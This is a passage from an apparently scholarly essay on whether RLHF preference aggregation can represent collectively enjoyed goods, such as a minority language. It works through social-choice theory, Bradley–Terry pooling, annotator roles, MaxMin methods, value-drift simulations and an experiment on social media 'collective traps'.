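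Caring about other people is not enough to produce this pattern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss recursive utility functions, in which one person's utility depends partly on another's. Suppose two friends have private well-being $p_A$ and $p_B$, and each gives the other's utility a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$U_A = p_A + wU_B, \qquad U_B = p_B + wU_A$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

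$$U_A = \frac{p_A + w\,p_B}{1-w^2}$$

Concern for friends' private well-being is a separable function if each friend's well-being depends only on that friend's own situation. Someone who cared about her friends only in this way would be pleased to see each of them switch to whichever language served them best, but a speaker who values talking with them would not. A model of a shared language therefore needs to include participation more than altruism.

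None of this prevents us from adding people's utilities together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under certain assumptions about rationality, a social objective must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Every function in this sum takes the whole outcome $x$ as its input, including what other people do. For three equally weighted speakers with the preferences above, the total is 12 if all three use the majority language, 8 if one switches to the minority language, 10 if two switch, and 18 if all three switch. The sum correctly ranks full participation highest, even though the first switch lowers the total. It would fail to represent the shared good only if we replaced $x$ with each person's own share of the outcome.

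### The objection that preferences are too thin

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong material for this job. They want developers to align AI systems together with the institutions that shape them, such as companies, markets and regulators, and they argue that this requires a richer way to represent what people value. Their target is any model in which preferences only have to satisfy mathematical conditions and contain no information about where they came from or what justifies them. They count RLHF as an example. (Tan Zhi-Xuan is a lead author of both this paper and *Beyond Preferences*, so the agreement between them is not independent support.)

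One criticism is that preferences don't include the reasons behind them. A ranking can show that somebody puts honesty first, but not that they do so because honesty makes trust possible. Two villagers might both prefer a future with their language to one without it, the first because they want to talk with the neighbours and the second because they want the old words to stay in use. If everybody in the village could speak the language every day, but only with machines, the second villager might be satisfied, while the first would have lost nearly everything that mattered to them. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their original rankings.

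A defender of preferences can correctly reply that a longer ranking, with the machine-speaking future included, would distinguish the two villagers. Edelman and colleagues come close to granting this when they say that preference models cannot represent justifications "without impractically large state spaces". But a developer can't ask about every possible future. If it knows *why* people want something, it can make a reasonable guess about cases it never asked about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about listing a person's preferences over entire histories of the universe. The list would be enormous and still give little guidance about a new choice.

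Another complaint is that we cannot use preferences to distinguish rules that constitute a practice from rules that regulate it. A regulating rule governs something that people could do anyway, such as talking loudly in a library. A constitutive rule makes an action count as something, as when a wave counts as a greeting in Taylor's example. Similarly, some languages have a formal word for "you" that shows respect only because a convention makes it count as respectful. If we know only that a speaker prefers people to follow both the library rule and the convention for "you", we can't tell that the two rules are of different kinds.

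Whether individual preferences can express a shared good depends on how we describe the options. If we describe only the sounds people make, a ranking will miss the respect those sounds express, but a speaker can directly rank an option described as the young addressing the old respectfully. So preferences can be about practices and their meanings, but only if the descriptions include those meanings. This conclusion is weaker than Taylor's thesis that some goods exist irreducibly "for us", but it does mean that the people who write the options need to understand the practice.

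The complaint that preferences reduce social meaning to private benefit is less convincing. Edelman and colleagues concede that preference models "can technically model social phenomena via notions such as other-regarding preferences". They object that such models don't do so naturally, and that the models explain norm-following by either an invented inner reward or some practical advantage. But a table in the same paper lists "Cannot model shared norms" among the problems with preferences, which seems inconsistent with the concession. Arrow's believer in equality ranks states by a standard unrelated to personal gain, and a utility function for that person would just record the ranking in numbers, without implying that the person benefits.

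The remaining objection is mostly about learning what people value. They can express a shared good as a preference, but only if someone thinks to ask them about it. A developer could ask for infinitely many comparisons, so it has to choose a few, and Edelman and colleagues argue that choosing them requires some prior idea of what people might value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, an interviewer has to know that questions about keeping promises under pressure are relevant. Similarly, to find out whether someone values a language as something people do together, the interviewer has to ask them to compare futures that differ in who talks to whom.

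### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value* instead. The name comes partly from the philosophical distinction between thin concepts such as "good", which evaluate something without describing it much, and thick ones such as "cruel" or "honest", which both evaluate and describe. A thick model limits what can count as a value or a norm without choosing anyone's values. They compare this to a grammar, which determines how sentences fit together but leaves people free to say what they like.

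The limits can take several forms. A model might count as values only the things people consider part of living well, excluding things they want merely as a means, such as money. It might count a rule as a norm only if a community practises it or arrived at it through a legitimate process. It might include a value only if it holds up from many points of view, or only if people would regard adopting it as an improvement on what they valued before.

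For a shared language, the most promising requirement is to look at practice. Edelman and colleagues describe models in which a learning system identifies norms by detecting collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. Suppose the people of a bilingual village use the majority language for almost everything but switch to the minority language at funerals, even those who speak it badly. A model based only on individual tastes would have trouble explaining the switch. A model that included norms could infer that the village has a rule about funerals, and might then predict that people will want a eulogy in the minority language even if they write their shopping lists in the majority one.

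Edelman and colleagues argue that writing values down in plain text, as developers do in a constitution, is not enough, because text has no structure to show how principles relate to one another. Their example is "The AI should be fun", which came from an exercise in collecting principles from the public. "Protect minority languages" has a similar problem, since it doesn't specify what an assistant should do when a minority-language speaker in a hurry writes to it in the majority language.

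But thick models also have drawbacks. A filter that removes whatever people want only as a means could discard much of the case for a language, since many speakers want it for jobs, schooling and dealing with officials. Someone also has to design the filter, and Arrow's remark that deciding which preferences count is a value judgment applies here too. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "Still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. One of their open research questions is how economic systems could account for cases where one person's flourishing depends on the community's well-being, which is very close to the problem of collectively enjoyed goods. Thick models also don't have to start from a group. The moral graph, one of the few working examples, begins with interviews of individuals.

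### Asking what we should do

Edelman and colleagues also claim that some social decisions do not come from individual preferences, because people sometimes decide as members of a group. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who calls this team reasoning. Each member asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" and then does their part.

Suppose a village hall holds a social evening in the minority language on Tuesdays and another in the majority language on Thursdays. Marta and Ion each have time for one evening a week and decide separately when to go. Each goes to see the other, and both would rather talk in the minority language. The first number in each cell is Marta's payoff and the second is Ion's.

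| | Ion goes on Tuesday | Ion goes on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| **Marta goes on Tuesday** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Marta goes on Thursday** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Marta thinks Ion will go on Tuesday with probability $p$, she can expect $2p$ points from Tuesday and $1-p$ from Thursday. Tuesday is better for her if $p$ is more than one third. But Ion is making the same calculation about Marta, so neither can decide without guessing what the other will guess. If they have both gone on Thursdays for years, each has a good reason to keep doing so, although both would prefer to change.

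Team reasoning solves their problem. They compare the four combinations, see that going together on Tuesday is best for both, and each does their part. This works as long as each can trust the other to reason the same way.

We could try to get the same result by changing their individual preferences. If each of them cares about the total and not just their own payoff, the numbers in the table become 4, 0, 0 and 2, but Marta still needs to think there is more than a one-third chance of Ion going on Tuesday. If we instead give each of them a bonus of 1.5 points for choosing Tuesday, whatever the other does, Marta will always go on Tuesday, but only because we have misdescribed her as preferring to sit alone in the hall on Tuesday, worth 1.5 points, over spending an evening with Ion on Thursday, worth 1.

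Public goods are different in this respect. Suppose writing an entry for a free online dictionary takes 3 points of effort and gives Marta and Ion 2 points of benefit each. If Marta cares only about herself, writing an entry leaves her a point worse off. If she cares equally about both of them, it is a net gain of one point, whatever Ion does. Caring about their combined total is enough to get the dictionary written, but not to get them both to the hall on Tuesday.

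Team reasoning cannot in general be rewritten as individual preference, because it is a way of getting from preferences to a decision. But individual preferences can express the good itself. Marta and Ion both rank Tuesday together first, and asking them to rank the four combinations would reveal this. Somebody who only watched them arrive every Thursday would conclude that they preferred the majority language. AI agents that act for people could make things worse. Edelman and colleagues warn that agents trained to optimize individual preferences may fail to cooperate. If two assistants each booked the best evening for their own user, given the other user's habits, they would keep booking Thursdays.

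### Wants and judgments

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who compare replies for a developer usually answer questions such as how well a reply follows the user's instructions. These answers, which the researchers call "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, often don't express what the rater wants. A rater can judge that a reply is a good formal letter without wanting the letter, or wanting anyone to send it.

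The same paper distinguishes three kinds of preference that people tend to conflate. *Welfare preferences* concern what is good for the person who has them. *All-things-considered preferences* also take in moral and social considerations. *Elicited preferences* are whatever a developer's method collects. In the paper's example, most users say they would personally enjoy a model that could write copyrighted short stories. This may be good evidence about their immediate welfare, but it doesn't show that they think such a model would be good overall. The choices in the tax-letter case were elicited preferences too, and they left out what the speakers wanted for their community.

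If people are giving judgments, we also need to know why the developer should listen to them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles for annotators, the people who rate replies. For example, a developer might ask speakers of a minority language whether its assistant should use that language with bilingual users.

On the *extension* model, annotators apply the developer's own views to cases it has no time to judge itself. The natural question to ask them is which reply best fits company policy, so a speaker in this role has no occasion to say what would be good for her village. The developer can overrule any answer it dislikes. Coyne finds this model in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers said they were aligning the system to their own preferences and chose annotators partly for agreeing with them.

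On the *evidence* model, annotators know something the developer doesn't, which might be a matter of fact, such as whether teenagers would use the language more if the assistant did. For questions like this, Coyne would choose people with relevant expertise, and thinks a majority verdict can be reasonable, by an argument that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If three people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, which is worse than relying on one person.

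The evidence can also be about what the community thinks. Coyne would then normally want a representative group of annotators and would keep the percentages instead of reporting only the majority view, because the developer is trying to learn how opinion is spread. If sixty per cent of speakers would like something, reporting that "speakers would like this" leaves out the other forty per cent.

On the *authority* model, annotators are entitled to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it disagrees. They have this authority because they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions. Coyne recommends this model for politically controversial questions, and the status of a minority language is often one. But its speakers are a small share of the country, so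 it matters a great deal which population the annotators represent. Li has a similar worry about hospitals, where nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis, and pooling everyone's preferences can hide the difference.

Vague instructions leave annotators to choose which role to answer in. If a developer asks only which reply is more helpful, some people may answer for the company, some for themselves and some for their community. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects that it partly explains why annotators often disagree. The proposed remedy is to split the task into separate questions and treat each in the way that suits it.

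Asking for judgments makes it easier for individuals to express a shared good. Someone who has moved away from a village and no longer speaks its language can still judge that the language is good for the village, even if she gets nothing from it herself. But judgments about the same subject are often logically connected, which creates a problem when we combine them.

### When a majority contradicts itself

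Conitzer and colleagues mention briefly that simple ways of pooling judgments can lead to "logically inconsistent conclusions", and cite work by Christian List and Philip Pettit. Philosophers call the problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose three speakers consider these claims:

- **Decline:** Young people will stop using the language unless the assistant uses it with them.
- **Loss:** It would be bad for the community if young people stopped using the language.
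- **Policy:** The assistant should use the language with young people by default.

All three speakers agree that the policy is right if both of the other claims are true, and wrong otherwise. They vote as follows.

| | Decline | Loss | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each speaker is consistent. Bruno thinks the language will decline but doesn't mind, while Clara cares about the language but thinks it will be fine without the assistant's help. Yet a majority accepts each claim in favour of the policy, and a majority rejects the policy. This differs from a voting cycle, which needs at least three options, because every vote here is yes or no.

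The developer could derive the policy from the majority's views on decline and loss, in which case the assistant would use the minority language. If the developer instead followed the speakers' vote on the policy itself, the assistant would not use that language. Coyne's advice to split up the task favours the first method, because decline is a factual matter that experts might help with and loss is for the community to judge. But the developer would then be adopting a policy that two of the three speakers reject. If the speakers are there as a mini-legislature, it is hard to see what would entitle the developer to do that.

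A developer that recorded only the votes on the policy would see a two-to-one majority against it, but would not see that two of the three speakers think losing the language would be bad for the community. If a school survey then convinced Clara that young people were giving up the language, she would change her vote, and the majority would support the policy. A developer that had also recorded her reasons could have predicted this without asking her again.

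## What pairwise feedback and pooling leave out, in a worked model

People can express a preference for keeping a shared language if someone asks them to compare futures that differ in who speaks it, but raters in RLHF usually compare replies. In a small model with invented numbers, the language can drop out of an assistant's objective because no comparison involves it, or because pooling gives too little weight to the people who care about it most.

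### A language that needs sixty speakers

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, and 100 of them speak a minority language as well as the majority one. Each of these 100 speakers values a majority-language reply 1 point more than a minority-language reply with the same content, because it is more fluent. The minority language's survival is worth 5 points to each of them, and it survives only if at least 60 of them use it with the assistant. The threshold is a simple way to make each speaker's benefit depend on what the others do. Real languages don't depend on a chatbot like this or die at a fixed number of speakers.

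A speaker's utility is then

$$u_i = c_i + 5L$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if that speaker uses the majority language and 0 if not, and $L$ is 1 if the minority language survives and 0 if it doesn't.

The developer asks each speaker to compare two replies, one in each language. Suppose each speaker takes the others' use as fixed and thinks the total is nowhere near 60. One speaker's choice then cannot change $L$, so the majority-language reply leads by

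$$(1 + 5L) - (0 + 5L) = 1$$

The 5 points cancel whether the speaker thinks the language is thriving or doomed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead means that speakers pick the majority-language reply 73% of the time. The reward model learns this lead, and if the developer optimizes the assistant hard against the reward model, the assistant always answers speakers in the majority language. Each speaker then gets 1 point for convenience and nothing for the language. If all 100 had used the minority language, each would have had 5 points, so training on their choices leaves each of them 4 points worse off.

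This would not change if speakers considered how their own choice affects the language's survival. One person's use decides whether the language survives only if exactly 59 of the other 99 speakers use it. The 5 points would outweigh the 1 point of convenience only if a speaker thought the chance of this was above 20%. Even if each of the others independently had a 60% chance of using the language, the chance of exactly 59 doing so would be only about 8%. Speakers who took that 8% chance into account would still choose the majority-language reply about 64% of the time.

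Gentler training that only matched the raters' choices wouldn't save the minority language either. The assistant would use it in 27% of its replies, so only about 27 speakers would be using it at any one time. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that keeps a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed split between raters. This is a sensible way to preserve real disagreement, but the speakers in this example all want the same things. The 27% comes only from the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes in everybody's choices.

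Universal use falls slightly short of the best outcome in the model. If exactly 60 speakers used the language and the other 40 enjoyed the convenience, the speakers' total would be 540 points, compared with 500 under universal use. In Goemans's terms, the 40 would be withholding surplus contributions, and someone would have to choose them.

### Two societies with identical feedback

A second society in the model differs only in that its speakers put no value on the survival of the language. They find the majority language as convenient as the first society's speakers do, so their choices between replies have the same probabilities.

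| | Language worth 5 to each speaker | Language worth 0 to each speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for the majority-language reply | 73% | 73% |
| Points per speaker if all use the majority language | 1 | 1 |
| Points per speaker if all use the minority language | 5 | 0 |

Any training method that uses only these choices will produce the same assistant in both societies, so the assistant will use the wrong language in one of them. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Recruiting more raters would only make the estimate of 73% more precise. The developer could guess how likely it is to be in each society. If it thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that speakers valued the minority language at 5 points, using that language would have the higher expected value. But the comparisons would give the developer no reason to revise its guess.

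The closest published result is a theorem about disagreement in general, from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of a reply, and that training questions are distributed like those the assistant will later receive. Under these assumptions, the effect of pooled RLHF on people's welfare depends only on, for each question, the share of raters who prefer each reply. On average, the trained assistant benefits each person as much as one that answers every question by copying the choice of a randomly picked rater. Since the share is 73% in both societies, the theorem also implies that pooled RLHF treats them alike.

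Their framework does not cover the value of the language itself, because it calculates a person's welfare by averaging over separate questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that richer features can represent nonlinear utilities, such as diminishing returns to a longer answer. But no feature of a single reply records how many other speakers are using the language. The tenth speaker to use it adds nothing, but the sixtieth adds 5 points for each of 100 people.

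The same paper measures how much one person's participation affects someone else by retraining the model without the first person's data. In the language example, this measure is zero for every speaker, because removing any one of them leaves the share at 73% and the assistant unchanged. Together, the speakers' choices leave them 400 points worse off, but an audit that checked raters one at a time would not detect this loss.

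### Personal models and group models

Personalization avoids pooling and helps people whose tastes in replies differ from the majority's. Halpern and colleagues explain that a developer rarely has enough data to train a separate reward model for each user, so it describes each user by a few numbers, such as weights on shared components of reward, and estimates them from a handful of that user's choices. In the language example, though, each speaker's personal model would learn the same one-point lead for the majority language, so a hundred personal assistants would together do exactly what the single assistant did.

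Other methods sort people into groups. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, argue that a society has several value systems and that merging them into one misrepresents its members. Their method learns how well each option serves each of a list of values, assuming that people largely agree about this. It then sorts people into clusters and gives each cluster its own weights on the values. The aim is to find clusters that differ clearly from one another and whose weights predict their members' choices well. They apply the method to real choices between train routes.

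Suppose we gave this method the speakers' choices, with fluency and the survival of the language as the two values. The majority-language reply is 1 point more fluent, but neither reply decides whether the language survives, so the difference in a speaker's score is

$$w_{\text{fluency}} \times 1 + w_{\text{language}} \times 0$$

Any positive weight on fluency predicts the same ranking, whatever the weight on language. Under the method, people also judge which option serves each value better, and a speaker might well say that the minority-language reply does more for the language. But she would still usually choose the majority-language reply overall, so the method would give fluency more weight than language, even though the language is worth five times as much.

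A later version could in principle do better. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare whole sequences of situations and actions, then train a separate policy for each cluster of people. They evaluate the method on two artificial decision problems. If the sequences covered a community's use of language over several years, speakers could show that they preferred those in which the language survived. This improvement would come from comparing futures rather than from sorting people into groups.

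### Asking about the policy

Suppose the developer does ask all 1,000 users about the future: should the assistant answer speakers in the minority language by default, so that the language survives? Each speaker would gain 5 points and lose 1, for a net gain of 4. The other 900 users would each lose 0.3 points, perhaps because the work would delay features they want. Protecting the language would raise total utility by 130 points, since the speakers would gain 400 and everyone else would lose 270.

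If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a speaker chooses protection 98.2% of the time and another user 42.6% of the time. The pooled share is

$$0.1 \times 0.982 + 0.9 \times 0.426 \approx 0.48$$

so protection narrowly loses. The question now includes the shared good, and everyone's preferences influence their answers, but pooling still gives the wrong result by the standard of total utility.

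This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. Near the middle, a slightly stronger preference noticeably raises the chance that someone acts on it, but a person who already chooses protection 98% of the time can hardly choose it more often. A speaker's preference is about 13 times as strong as an opponent's, yet it moves the speaker's choices only about six and a half times as far from 50%. Since there are nine opponents for each speaker, protection wins on total utility but loses on pooled choices. If each speaker valued protection at 40 points instead of 4, the pooled share would rise only from 48.1% to 48.3%. Adding speakers would raise it more, but in a population of 1,000 the pooled share doesn't reach half until there are 134 speakers, while total utility favours protection once there are 70.

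Randomness in people's choices helps the speakers here. If everybody always chose the option they preferred, however slightly, protection would get exactly 10%, the speakers' share of the population. The weak opponents nearly cancel one another out only because they often choose protection. Halpern and colleagues report a related theorem by Gölz and colleagues about the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility available to the total that training achieves. For standard reward learning, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how decisively people choose.

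Nash learning from human feedback has the best worst-case guarantee available when each person contributes one anonymous comparison. It trains an assistant whose replies do as well as possible in comparisons against any rival's. But with only two options, it selects whichever gets more than half the choices, so it would reject protection too.

Pooling of this kind is a form of Borda count, an observation about RLHF that *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) credits to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023). The mathematics is older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. The Borda count's tendency to favour broadly acceptable options doesn't help the speakers here, because with only two options there is no compromise to choose, and an option's Borda score is its share of the choices.

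Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for things that influence people's judgments but that the developer does not observe, such as whether a rater in this example speaks the language. Dai and Fleisig describe a comparable gap within a single person, who might prefer both longer replies and replies without gender stereotypes but care much more that the final model avoids stereotypes.

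### When more questions help

The developer could also get 48% from a different population, in which all 1,000 users oppose protection by about 0.075 points each. Total utility would then be 75 points against protection, compared with 130 points in favour in the original population. Halpern and colleagues explain that identical pooled choices can come from populations with different total welfare, unless the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with the strength of the preference for it.

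This is also a failure of identification, but the developer can address it by asking each person twice and recording who answered, which distinguishes the two populations. A person's two answers agree about 56% of the time in the original population, because 10% of people nearly always choose protection, but only about 50% of the time in the population of mild opponents. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Asking people to choose the best of three options can also provide more information, as can recording how long they take to decide.

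None of this would help with the original comparison of replies. If a speaker answered it a thousand times, the answers would reveal their one-point preference for the majority language very precisely, but nothing about the 5 points. That failure happens because the language is a shared good. The 48% problem can affect any minority with strong preferences, even when the benefits are individual. The arithmetic would be the same if 100 colour-blind users would each gain 4 points from a change to the assistant's charts.

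### Averaging preferences instead of choices

One way to avoid the flattened curve is to estimate each person's preferences first and then average them. An earlier project proposed doing this with data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) describes what happens when a population consists of a majority and a minority, each in agreement within itself. Each person's preferences are a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. All the arrows have the same length so that no one has undue influence.

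If everybody is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputed decisions. A minority of 30% wins close to 30% of them if its preferences are nearly the same as the majority's, and almost none if they are nearly opposite. This happens because the average arrow points mostly in the majority's direction, and the further apart the groups are, the more completely the majority's arrow cancels the minority's. If decisions are spread evenly over all directions, a minority of 10% wins about 7% of disputed decisions when the arrows are at right angles, and about 2% when they are 150 degrees apart.

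The two groups' preferences on protecting the language point in exactly opposite directions. With arrows of equal length, the average is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, which is against protection. With the original utilities, it is $0.1 \times 4 - 0.9 \times 0.3 = +0.13$, which favours it. The speakers lose in the first case because giving everyone the same total influence removes the difference between the speakers' 4 points and the others' 0.3, not because of averaging itself.

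A developer might have good reason to do that, because people can exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when raters' choices are noisy, a person can always gain from pooled RLHF by acting as though their preferences were stronger than they are. Equal lengths rule out exaggeration but not other kinds of strategic misreporting. Feffer finds that a large enough majority, with preferences close enough to the minority's, can misreport its own preferences to cancel the minority's influence completely.

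Choosing one person at random and following their preferences would give a minority its proportional share and give nobody a reason to lie. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule can lose an unlimited amount of welfare in the worst case. Their proof uses a small group with a very strong preference and a large majority that weakly prefers the opposite, as in the protection example. They found that this pattern did not generally arise in four datasets, on kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and replies from language models. Because none of those datasets is about attitudes to a language, they are weak evidence about such attitudes.

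The random rule also works differently for a shared good. In their framework, choosing one person to settle every question gives the same expected welfare as choosing a new person for each question, but in the language example the results differ. If the developer chooses one person to settle everything, there is a 10% chance that person is a speaker and the language survives. If it chooses a new person for each reply, only about ten speakers at a time will be using the language, and it will die. The expected value to each speaker is 1.4 points under the single draw and 0.9 under repeated draws.

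### Protecting the worst-off group

Instead of maximizing total utility, perhaps the developer should train a separate reward model for each group and choose the policy under which the lowest-scoring group does best. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, is based on this idea. It seems well suited to a small group of speakers, but it requires comparing the *levels* of different groups' scores. Pairwise choices reveal only the gaps between scores, so the developer has to decide where each group's zero is, and that decision can determine which policy is chosen.

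| How the developer sets the scores | With protection (speakers, others) | Without protection (speakers, others) | Policy that is best for the lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection counts as zero | 4, −0.3 | 0, 0 | No protection |
| Protection counts as zero | 0, 0 | −4, 0.3 | Protection |
| Each group's scores run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Tie |

The same preferences produce all three rows. If the baseline is an assistant that ignores the language, the 900 other users are the worst-off group, because only they lose from protection. If the baseline is an assistant that protects it, ending protection makes the speakers the worst-off group. A developer that used its current assistant as the baseline might favour one group without realising it.

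Wojtowicz and colleagues prefer to maximize total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. They measure each person's welfare against an assistant that chooses between the options at random, so protection is worth 2 points to each speaker and −0.15 to each of the others. Under an absolute minimum that lets nobody lose more than 0.2 points, full protection is acceptable. A relative minimum might instead let nobody lose more than a tenth of the most they could have gained. The other users could have gained at most 0.15 points, so they may lose at most 0.015, and the developer can protect the language at most 55% of the time. Under the relative rule, a small loss can count as much as a large one, because each loss is measured as a fraction of what that person could have gained.

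A 55% compromise is reasonable for many disagreements, but here it would fail because the minority language survives only if the assistant uses it in at least 60% of its conversations with speakers. The speakers would give up some convenience and the other users some of the features they wanted, and the language would still die. Developers who want to protect a good with a threshold need to check that a compromise meets that threshold.

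In a test with real data, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices in Community Alignment, a large dataset of comparisons between AI replies. Maximizing total utility, pooled RLHF, and random selection of a person each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Guaranteeing a minimum protected these people, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. Most of that loss came from a small number of people whose interests conflicted with everybody else's. These findings are about individuals with unusual preferences, and don't show how the method would perform for a group trying to maintain something together.

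### When values change during use

So far, people's values have stayed fixed while the developer measured them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates what might happen if values and assistants influenced each other. In these Google DeepMind simulations, 1,000 people each have a personal assistant. Each person's values are represented by 60 numbers, 40 for values shared across society and 20 for values specific to a local community. Society also has norms that change, and people do better when their values are close to those norms.

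At each step, four influences change a person's values: random exploration, the views of their social contacts, feedback from society, and the assistant. The assistant keeps a running estimate of the person's values and pulls those values back towards it. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull *alignment strength*. They acknowledge that the term isn't standard and that the pull could also be seen as a kind of AI influence.

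A stronger pull made people slower to adapt and lowered their utility when norms were changing. The mathematics for one person and one assistant shows why. If norms change at a steady rate, the person's values trail behind them by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}$$

steps, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its estimate, and $w$ is how quickly the person learns from society. With the default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. Without any pull from the assistant it would be 20, and with a pull of 0.5 it would be 120. In one simulation of a sudden change in norms, people with strongly aligned assistants stayed badly out of step but went on using them, because the assistants still matched their own outdated values. Assistants that updated their estimates faster did much less harm.

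Tomašev and colleagues also prove that when social influence is very strong compared with what people learn from their own surroundings, everyone's values converge on the average of what would suit each person. Suppose the 100 speakers would do best with a value of +1 and the other 900 users with −1. The average is −0.8, so the speakers would end up 1.8 away from what suits them, and the others only 0.2 away. The assistants don't cause this convergence, because in an unchanging society their estimates eventually catch up with their users' values and their pull disappears. But in an extension of the model where the developer's principles also pull on everyone, subcultures become somewhat less distinct even without strong social influence.

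These results are mainly about changing norms and about minorities in general. People in the basic simulation influence one another's values, but a person's utility depends only on how well they and their assistant fit society's norms, not on having others to share a practice with. One extension comes closer to modelling a shared good by letting the population's average values shape the norms. Slow adaptation by individuals then slows change across society. If norms follow people's values as quickly as people learn from norms, change runs at half its original speed when the assistants exert no pull, and at a third with the default pull.

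Whether slower change is bad depends on what is changing. In the simulation, if most of society stopped valuing a minority language, speakers who held on to it would count as poorly adapted, and an assistant that encouraged them would count as holding them back. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims, and accept that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary. For a shared language, there is also a practical reason to resist, because the speakers in the worked model would each be at least 4 points better off if something kept 60 or more of them from adapting.

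## Experiments that compare individual with collective valuations

In the worked model, speakers chose the majority-language reply when everyone else's behaviour stayed fixed, but were better off if they all used the minority language. Real people show a similar reversal when they value social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would want to give up TikTok or Instagram alone, and then how they would value a break that everyone took together.

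### Putting a price on four weeks of TikTok

Bursztyn and colleagues recruited students through College Pulse, an online student survey company. In July 2023, 1,713 students began the TikTok survey. About two-thirds had used the app in the past month, and 57% of those users agreed to join a study in which they might have to deactivate their accounts. After excluding students who failed attention checks or rejected their own valuations twice, the researchers had 371 users and 336 non-users. That August and September, they surveyed 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users, and asked 272 other students the same questions about map apps.

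The payment rule gave students a reason to answer honestly. A student names the lowest sum she would accept for deactivating her account for four weeks, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is higher than her price, she gets the full offer and deactivates. If it is lower, she keeps her account and gets nothing. Suppose her true price is $50. If she asks for $80 and the computer offers $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she asks for $30 and the computer offers $40, she deactivates for $10 less than her true price. So she does best by naming $50. In practice, students chose repeatedly between keeping the account and deactivating it for a given sum, until their answers narrowed the price to a $20 range.

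Users first stated the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their own accounts while everyone else stayed on the platform. They then answered again, assuming that the researchers had also offered the other participating students at their university money to leave. Finally, they said what they would choose if the researchers picked them to decide for all participating students, including themselves.

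In the final question, each student first chose between a break for everyone and no break, with no money for herself either way. If she chose the break, she then chose between it and no break plus a payment, such as $40. Turning down the $40 showed that the break was worth at least that much to her. The other students would receive the sums they had already asked for, so she had little reason to worry about their losses. If she went back to the app during the four weeks, the researchers would end the break for everyone and pay her nothing. Without that rule, she could have imposed a break on the campus while still using the app herself.

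In the table, a positive figure is the average payment students wanted for accepting the change, and a negative figure is what they would have given up to get it.

| Who stops using the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user answering | $55 | $47 |
| The user answering, after the others have had an offer to stop | $39 | $37 |
| All participating users, according to users | −$24 | −$6 |
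| All participating users, according to non-users | −$65 | −$39 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, adds a TikTok figure of −$43, which matches the paper. The figure is the average of the users' −$24 and the non-users' −$65, weighted by their numbers in the final sample, and not a further drop among the same people. Non-users are overrepresented in that sample because only users had to agree to a possible deactivation. Weighting by the proportions among students who began the survey would give about −$38. The summary also describes the $55 as what students would pay for access, but the experiment measured how much they wanted to be paid to give it up, which is often more.

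### Fear of missing out

On these averages, a user who left TikTok while others stayed would be $55 worse off than if they had stayed too, and staying is $24 worse than a joint break in which everyone leaves. Leaving alone is therefore $79 worse than the joint break. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which each person has a reason to stay on a platform that they would prefer nobody used. When no money was on offer, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose the joint break. The Instagram result is weaker, since the median Instagram user wanted about $10 to accept the joint break.

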